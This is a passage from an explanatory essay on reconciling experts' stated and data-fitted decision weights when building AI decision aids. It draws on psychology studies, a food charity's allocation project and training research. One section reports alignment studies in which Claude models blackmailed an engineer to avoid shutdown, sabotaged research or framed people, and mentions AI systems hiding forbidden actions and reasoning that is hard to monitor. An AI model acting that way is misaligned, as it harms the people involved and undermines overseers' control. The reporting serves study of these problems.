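The original models, which had never learned the invented preferences, gave answers nearly unrelated to these weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models had learned something they could report. To improve their reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the customers and tested them on the other half. This also improved their reports on decisions that had never been part of the training, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. In those cases the models could report only their own assumptions about the customer.

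After training, the correlations were between those that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing movies (0.57) and homes (0.80 and above). Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught a model to describe Macbeth, without the model examining how it chooses. A developer who only wants accurate reports may not care which happened, but it could matter if later training changed the model's choices without changing its descriptions.

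Later models seem better at reporting how much weight they give each attribute, without special training. In *Worth the Weight*, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one, using Cash and Oppenheimer's method. GPT-4o's reports were less accurate than people's, but those from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate.

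That result may not extend to medicine. In the diagnosis tasks of Yamin and colleagues, GPT-5's stated trade-off between false alarms and missed cases described its decisions poorly. Homes are a common subject of advice and advertising, so a model's training text includes a great deal about what people want in them. It probably includes much less about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case of heart disease.

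Developers could also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but it is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers therefore still have to check an aid's explanations as they would check the doctor's, with pairs of test cases that differ in one cue.

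### Principles drawn from people's reasons

An AI decision aid can use both an expert's stated policy and her revealed one. Her explanations can suggest what her principles might be, and her decisions can then show which of those principles she follows. The January 2026 system from Bell and colleagues partly works this way.

Once the system has drawn candidate principles from people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, a language model uses each principle on its own to guess which answers people chose, skipping comparisons where the principle doesn't apply. The score for a principle is:

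score = correct guesses / (comparisons where it applies + 9)

The added 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to 100 comparisons and is right about 70 of them scores 0.64, while one that applies to only three and is right about all of them scores 0.25. For a prescribing aid, this penalty could remove the most important rule, such as never giving the drug to anyone who has had a dangerous reaction to it. Bell and colleagues avoid some of this danger by taking half of the final list from people's general statements about how AI should behave. They can't score those principles against choices, so they favor ones that many people had expressed in similar terms.

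The resulting list had ten principles. The researchers showed 51 people this list and one inferred from choices without reasons, and 41 preferred the new list for their own use. But when another 50 people judged the principles one at a time, they liked both lists' principles about equally and rated those inferred without reasons as somewhat fairer. People seem to have preferred the new list for what it covered as a whole, since many who explained their choice mentioned safety, ethics or fairness.

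Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, one on each list, and gave both 100 hostile requests. The researchers coded the answers themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of answers from the copy trained on the new list, compared with 37 percent from the other copy. The two copies scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

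The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from people's reasons, because the new list also included principles from general statements. Those principles emphasized safety, which may explain most of the difference in harmful answers. A third list, built from choices and reasons without the general statements, would have separated the two influences. With this method, a doctor would explain each of a few hundred decisions in a sentence. That is more work than a questionnaire, but it might reveal why she gives older patients lower priority.

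### Training on principles or on cases

Developers can also train a policy into a model, using examples of good decisions, documents about the principles behind them, or both. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training material at Anthropic. They were trying to fix the bad behavior that Claude models from 2025 sometimes showed in fictional tests. In one test, a model about to be shut down could blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

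The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over the three tests, after different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22 percent |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 3 percent |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1 percent |
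| The same kind of advice, without a final revision to fit the constitution | 19 percent |

Examples of the right action helped little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons helped much more. The most efficient examples were those in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked with about a tenth as much text as the first set, even though they bore little resemblance to the tests. Advice wasn't enough by itself, since most of the benefit disappeared when Claude didn't revise its answers to fit the constitution (last row).

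The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior, while training on cases like the tests didn't improve results on that assessment. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on such cases. A hospital could make the same mistake by training a decision aid on the cases it will later use to decide whether to approve the aid.

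This mainly compares cases with reasons to cases without them, since the advice examples are cases too. In a more direct test of training on principles, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the material was aimed at blackmail. Models trained this way gave somewhat different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. The models had learned the policy better as a description of a character than as their own. Kutasov and colleagues think principles and examples work best together.

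*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to combine stated principles with past choices. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing a set of principles, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which principles they had read about first. A document explaining Lee's or Moreno's reasons might likewise teach a prescribing aid how to respond to the new trial, which it can't learn from their identical decisions.

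OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from early experiments with documents that portray AI systems as behaving well or badly. Documents about bad behavior made a model behave worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. The companies used different documents and models, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

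Anthropic later became less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior in only a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues had tested their methods mostly on small and medium-sized models, and had warned that their tests couldn't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. By May 2026, Anthropic had used those methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Lindsey describes incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take.

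A developer who trains an aid on a doctor's principles should therefore test it on patients who differ from the training examples in ways that matter. If all the examples of dangerous reactions involve one drug, the developer could test the aid with a reaction to a closely related drug. An aid that learned the reason for the doctor's rule should at least flag the prescription, while one that learned only the examples may recommend it.

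## What experts accept when shown their stated and fitted weights

Instead of choosing between the doctor's two policies himself, a developer can show her the stated weights of 50, 30 and 20 next to the fitted weights of 70, 25 and 5, and ask her to resolve the difference. This is a small, practical version of the search for reflective equilibrium. Psychologists have shown judges their own fitted weights since the 1960s, usually to make them more accurate or to settle disagreements between them. The results of these studies give some idea of how far to trust the doctor's answer.

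### Feedback on a judge's own weights

A doctor who hears that one of her patients has had a heart attack learns little about how to weigh blood pressure, because low-risk patients have heart attacks too. In 1965 Todd and Hammond tried a different kind of feedback, now called cognitive feedback, which summarizes many cases. Dhami and Olsson (2008) explain in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* that it can describe the task (how well each cue predicts the outcome), the judge's own policy (her weights and her consistency), and the match between the two.

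Information about how much each cue matters to the correct answer can reveal mistakes that a judge's own weights can't. Kirwan and colleagues mention a study of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in which doctors gave heart rate less weight than any other cue. An analysis of cases settled by X-ray imaging found heart rate was the most important cue. A chart of the doctors' own weights would have shown them that they ranked heart rate last, but not that this was wrong.

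Karelaia and Hogarth compared types of feedback in studies where people practiced a judgment task. They had figures from before and after practice for 163 task environments, though some figures were missing. The table shows G × Rₛ, which is high when a judge's weights match the best ones and the judge applies them consistently.

| Feedback | Environments | Before practice | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
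| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| The judge's own policy | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| The task | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

These averages are hard to compare because judges who started lower had more room to improve. Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions on 91 of the environments to adjust for this and other differences. After adjustment, information about the task raised the gain by about 0.1, but feedback on the judge's own policy or on outcomes showed no benefit. In similar regressions predicting achievement (the correlation between judgments and outcomes), even information about the task had no significant effect.

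Doherty and colleagues are more enthusiastic, writing that showing people their own weights works much better than outcome feedback for learning complex tasks. They may have been thinking of studies that also gave people information about the task. Twenty-five environments are too few to rule out a small benefit, but a developer shouldn't expect the doctor to forecast heart attacks better just because she has seen her weights.

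She might still learn something about her values. In a prediction task, she most needs the right weights to compare with her own, and a chart of her weights doesn't include them. In a value task, she can compare the chart with what she thinks the weights should be. If she sees that family history has counted for 5 percent and thinks that is too little, she has found a conflict that she could not have learned about from outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without a criterion, so their results are not evidence about this use of feedback. They also excluded studies of conflict between people in which one person's judgments served as the criterion for another's.

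### Settling disputes between judges

Hammond proposed in 1965 that people who want the same thing can still disagree because they weigh the cues differently or apply their weights inconsistently. The lens model equation can describe this if a second judge takes the place of the outcome. Leaving out the residual term, it becomes:

agreement = G × R₁ × R₂

G is now the match between the two judges' fitted policies, and R₁ and R₂ are their consistencies. Two doctors with identical weights and consistencies of 0.8 would have judgments that correlate at only 0.64, so they could argue at length about priorities they already share.

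Experts who discuss only their principles can also overestimate how much they agree. Kirwan and colleagues describe two general practitioners who diagnosed ear infections from the appearance of the eardrum. The rules they stated would have led to the same diagnosis in about 80 percent of cases, but the rules fitted to their judgments agreed in only 58 percent.

In experiments by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, people who worked on a task together made their policies more alike but went on disagreeing almost as much. They gave up their old weights faster than they learned to apply new ones. For example, if the similarity between two judges' policies (G) rises from 0.7 to 0.9 while each judge's consistency falls from 0.9 to 0.8, their agreement only rises from 0.57 to 0.58. A decision aid would apply a doctor's new weights perfectly from the first day, but the doctor might not. If her prescriptions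 are erratic for a month after she revises her weights, that doesn't prove her revision was insincere.

Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program called POLICY, which let people in a dispute see one another's weights, change their own, and see how much they would still disagree. Dhami and Olsson cite a 1973 study in which this kind of feedback helped people reduce conflict faster. *Social judgment, feedback, and interpersonal learning in negotiation* (Thompson and DeHarpport, 1994) reports a similar benefit in bargaining. Negotiators who received a full diagnosis of their opponent's interests later judged those interests more accurately and reached agreements that served both sides better, but learning only the opponent's final outcome didn't help.

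Kirwan and colleagues report two attempts at such feedback with rheumatologists. In the first, two doctors judged which of 90 paper patients were suitable for an international study, and their judgments correlated at 0.63. They spent an hour discussing their decisions, then judged 30 more patients, with a correlation of 0.64. After they had seen charts of both fitted policies and talked for another hour, the correlation on 60 new patients was 0.76. With so few patients, the rise could easily be due to chance, and the extra hour of discussion may also have helped.

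The second attempt took place in a working clinic, where for three months three doctors could see everyone's fitted policy and the score it gave each arriving patient. The scores from two of the doctors' policies correlated at 0.54 before this and at 0.99 afterwards. The doctors' actual judgments must have agreed less than that, because doctors, unlike fitted policies, aren't perfectly consistent. One doctor may also have copied the other's scores from the screen, which would produce agreement without any reflection.

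General practitioners' reactions to this kind of analysis ranged from full acceptance to irritated dismissal. One center that had asked to take part wanted to dissociate itself from the study after large differences in prescribing emerged. Kirwan and colleagues note that doctors can easily discard a model whose results are unwelcome, and that people seem most reluctant to change their position on ethical matters. A doctor's refusal to accept her fitted weights is therefore weak evidence that they are wrong.

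### Two models of each person at a food charity

The fullest test of letting people choose between their own policies comes from 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Donors such as shops report surplus food, the charity's staff choose which organization gets it, and volunteers deliver it. The staff wanted an algorithm to help, partly because 20 percent of the organizations were getting 70 percent of the donations. This was mostly a value task, because nobody could look up the right balance between short trips and greater need.

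For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recruited 23 participants from the charity's staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. The organizations differed on cues such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, much like the doctor's fitted policy.

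In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each cue, tried the rules on a few cases and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so that the researchers could refit their learned models.

Fifteen participants finished the study and chose which of two models better represented their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rules they had written. Before they chose, the researchers labeled the models X and Y, drew both as graphs on the same scale, and went through every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answer. They revealed which model was which only after the participant had chosen.

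Many of the ten who chose the learned model had built it last, so it matched their current thinking. Others found it balanced the cues more subtly, or preferred its smooth scales to the abrupt steps in their own rules. Four of the five who chose their written rules thought those rules were better at weighing the factors that mattered and excluding the rest. A learned model might, for instance, favor larger organizations when the participant saw no reason to.

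The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, objected to the method itself because he didn't trust his case-by-case answers and thought policy should start from principles. His learned model predicted 90 percent of his new choices, while his written rules predicted only 76 percent. A member of the charity's staff chose her learned model, though she called her written rules appealing. Her rules favored poor areas, but her choices gave more weight to travel time because the comparisons made her think about daily operations. She said that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She may have been describing her values or giving in to a shortage of drivers that the charity could fix.

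Across the 14 people with complete figures, the learned models predicted an average of 83 percent of new choices and the written rules 78 percent. But the ten-to-five split isn't clear evidence for revealed policies, because writing rules had changed some people's views, and their later comparisons carried those changes into the learned models. One volunteer had sometimes favored small organizations and sometimes large ones, decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter, and then used the new comparisons to check whether that principle held up. The researchers also showed participants where each model had failed to predict their answers, which probably favored the model fitted to such answers.

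Participants also learned about one another. The staff had assumed that volunteers would put short drives first, but some volunteers' models gave need as much weight as travel time. One employee wondered whether she had been listening mainly to the people who complained. A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff's models gave those factors little weight.

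In the final algorithm, everyone's models voted on each donation, and the staff's models got more votes than any other group's. In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, it sent more food to poor areas than the staff had, and the typical trip was slightly shorter. Lee and colleagues had not yet tried it in daily use.

### What a weighted sum may leave out

The food charity's participants could choose only between two scoring rules, and a person may accept the better of two models while thinking both miss something. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Each interviewee chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained the choices aloud. The interviewees never saw models of their own choices, so the researchers, rather than the interviewees, worked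 out what a simple model would miss.

Half of the interviewees described cutoffs or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't express. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because she thought losing a parent was enormous suffering whether it happened to one child or two. A weighted sum would give the second child as much weight as the first. Several thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, when dialysis becomes more dangerous. Two others counted dependents only if they were young.

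Most interviewees said that weighting the patients' features best described their thinking, but they could give only rough priorities, not exact weights. Four changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed that they were relying on those hours as a sign of quality of life. If a developer had collected that person's principles at the start and choices at the end, the two would have conflicted only because the person had learned something in between.

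These explanations may be no more accurate than the one Hoffman's counseling psychologist gave, which predicted his judgments less well than a plain weighted sum. With only three choices per person, Keswani and colleagues couldn't check whether adding cutoffs would have improved the model. A developer can test each rule an expert describes by adding it to the model and seeing whether it improves predictions of new decisions. If it doesn't, the expert may still want the aid to follow the rule, but the rule is then part of her stated policy.

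### Endorsing a choice one never made

The doctor's acceptance of a policy is good evidence of what she wants only if she would have rejected a policy that didn't suit her. Experiments on "choice blindness" give some reason to doubt that she would. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces in photographs. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at the time on only 13 percent of these trials. On many of the others, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had.

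The effect extends beyond faces to moral opinions. In 2012 Hall and colleagues had people rate moral statements in a survey, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of them. When the participants reviewed their answers, 69 percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original position.

In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues ran a similar study in which they altered people's answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their attitudes also moved toward the false answers and had not fully moved back a week later. The change was larger among people who had been asked to argue for the position they supposedly held.

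If a developer mixed up two files and showed a doctor her colleague's fitted weights, she might accept them as her own and justify them. Even with the right file, she might defer to the chart because a computer produced it. But people in these experiments caught many of the switches, and the Plymouth doctors recognized their own policies more often than chance. The participants also had less reason to be careful than a doctor deciding how an aid will treat her patients.

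If an expert would have adopted quite different weights had the developer shown her another set, her endorsement reflects what she was shown more than anything she cares about. Sincerely adopting weights therefore doesn't seem enough to make them hers, though someone who thinks people construct their values might say it is, wherever the weights came from.

### Working through a disagreement

A developer can learn more from the doctor's acceptance by hiding which policy is which, concentrating on patients the policies treat differently, and asking her again later. If her patients' risk factors varied evenly and independently, her stated and fitted weights would lead to different decisions for about one patient in ten, or 30 in a file of 300. About 24 of them would get the drug only under the fitted weights, as Patient A does, and six only under the stated weights, as Patient B does.

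The developer waits two weeks after the interview so that the numbers she gave are less fresh in her mind. He then shows her the 30 patients without any weights or scores. For each patient, she sees two recommendations in random order, picks the one she would stand by, and writes down why.

For Patient B, she chooses to prescribe and writes that his family history makes a heart attack much more likely. The developer can check this factual claim against the research. If the research supports her, he has a reason independent of her approval to raise the fitted weight above 5 percent. If she had written that people who have watched a parent die deserve extra protection, no study could have settled it, and the hospital would have to decide whether to include that principle in the aid.

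She also chooses to prescribe for Patient A, because she thinks cholesterol as high as his is dangerous whatever else is true. She has now rejected each policy once. The compromise weights of 60, 25 and 15 would give both patients the drug, so the developer might be tempted to settle on them.

But her reason for treating A implies that she would also treat a man whose cholesterol is at 0.85 and who has no other risk factors. The compromise weights score him at 0.51, well below the cut-off of 0.62. If she would treat him, the aid needs a separate rule for very high cholesterol. If she wouldn't, something else about A influenced her, and the developer shouldn't turn her explanation into a rule.

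This check matters because a written reason may not be genuine. In Strandberg's experiment, arguing for a false answer made people more attached to it. A written reason is useful mainly because other people can examine it and it implies predictions about new patients. This is also why the expert should write it before learning which policy made which recommendation.

Her fitted weights came from judging patients one at a time, so doing it again may bring back the same habits, as the comparisons did for the employee who thought about travel times. So after the 30 patients, the developer should also show her the two policies as charts labeled X and Y, with a list of who would gain or lose the drug under each. He can add a colleague's policy as Z. If she finds Z as acceptable as the other two, her approval of any of them means little.

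Two weeks later he repeats some of the patients, with the recommendations in the opposite order, and asks whether she still wants each change. Suppose she stands by her decision about A but now refuses the drug to B. She hasn't made up her mind about patients like B, so the aid can leave those decisions to her and note that her stated and fitted weights lead to different recommendations.
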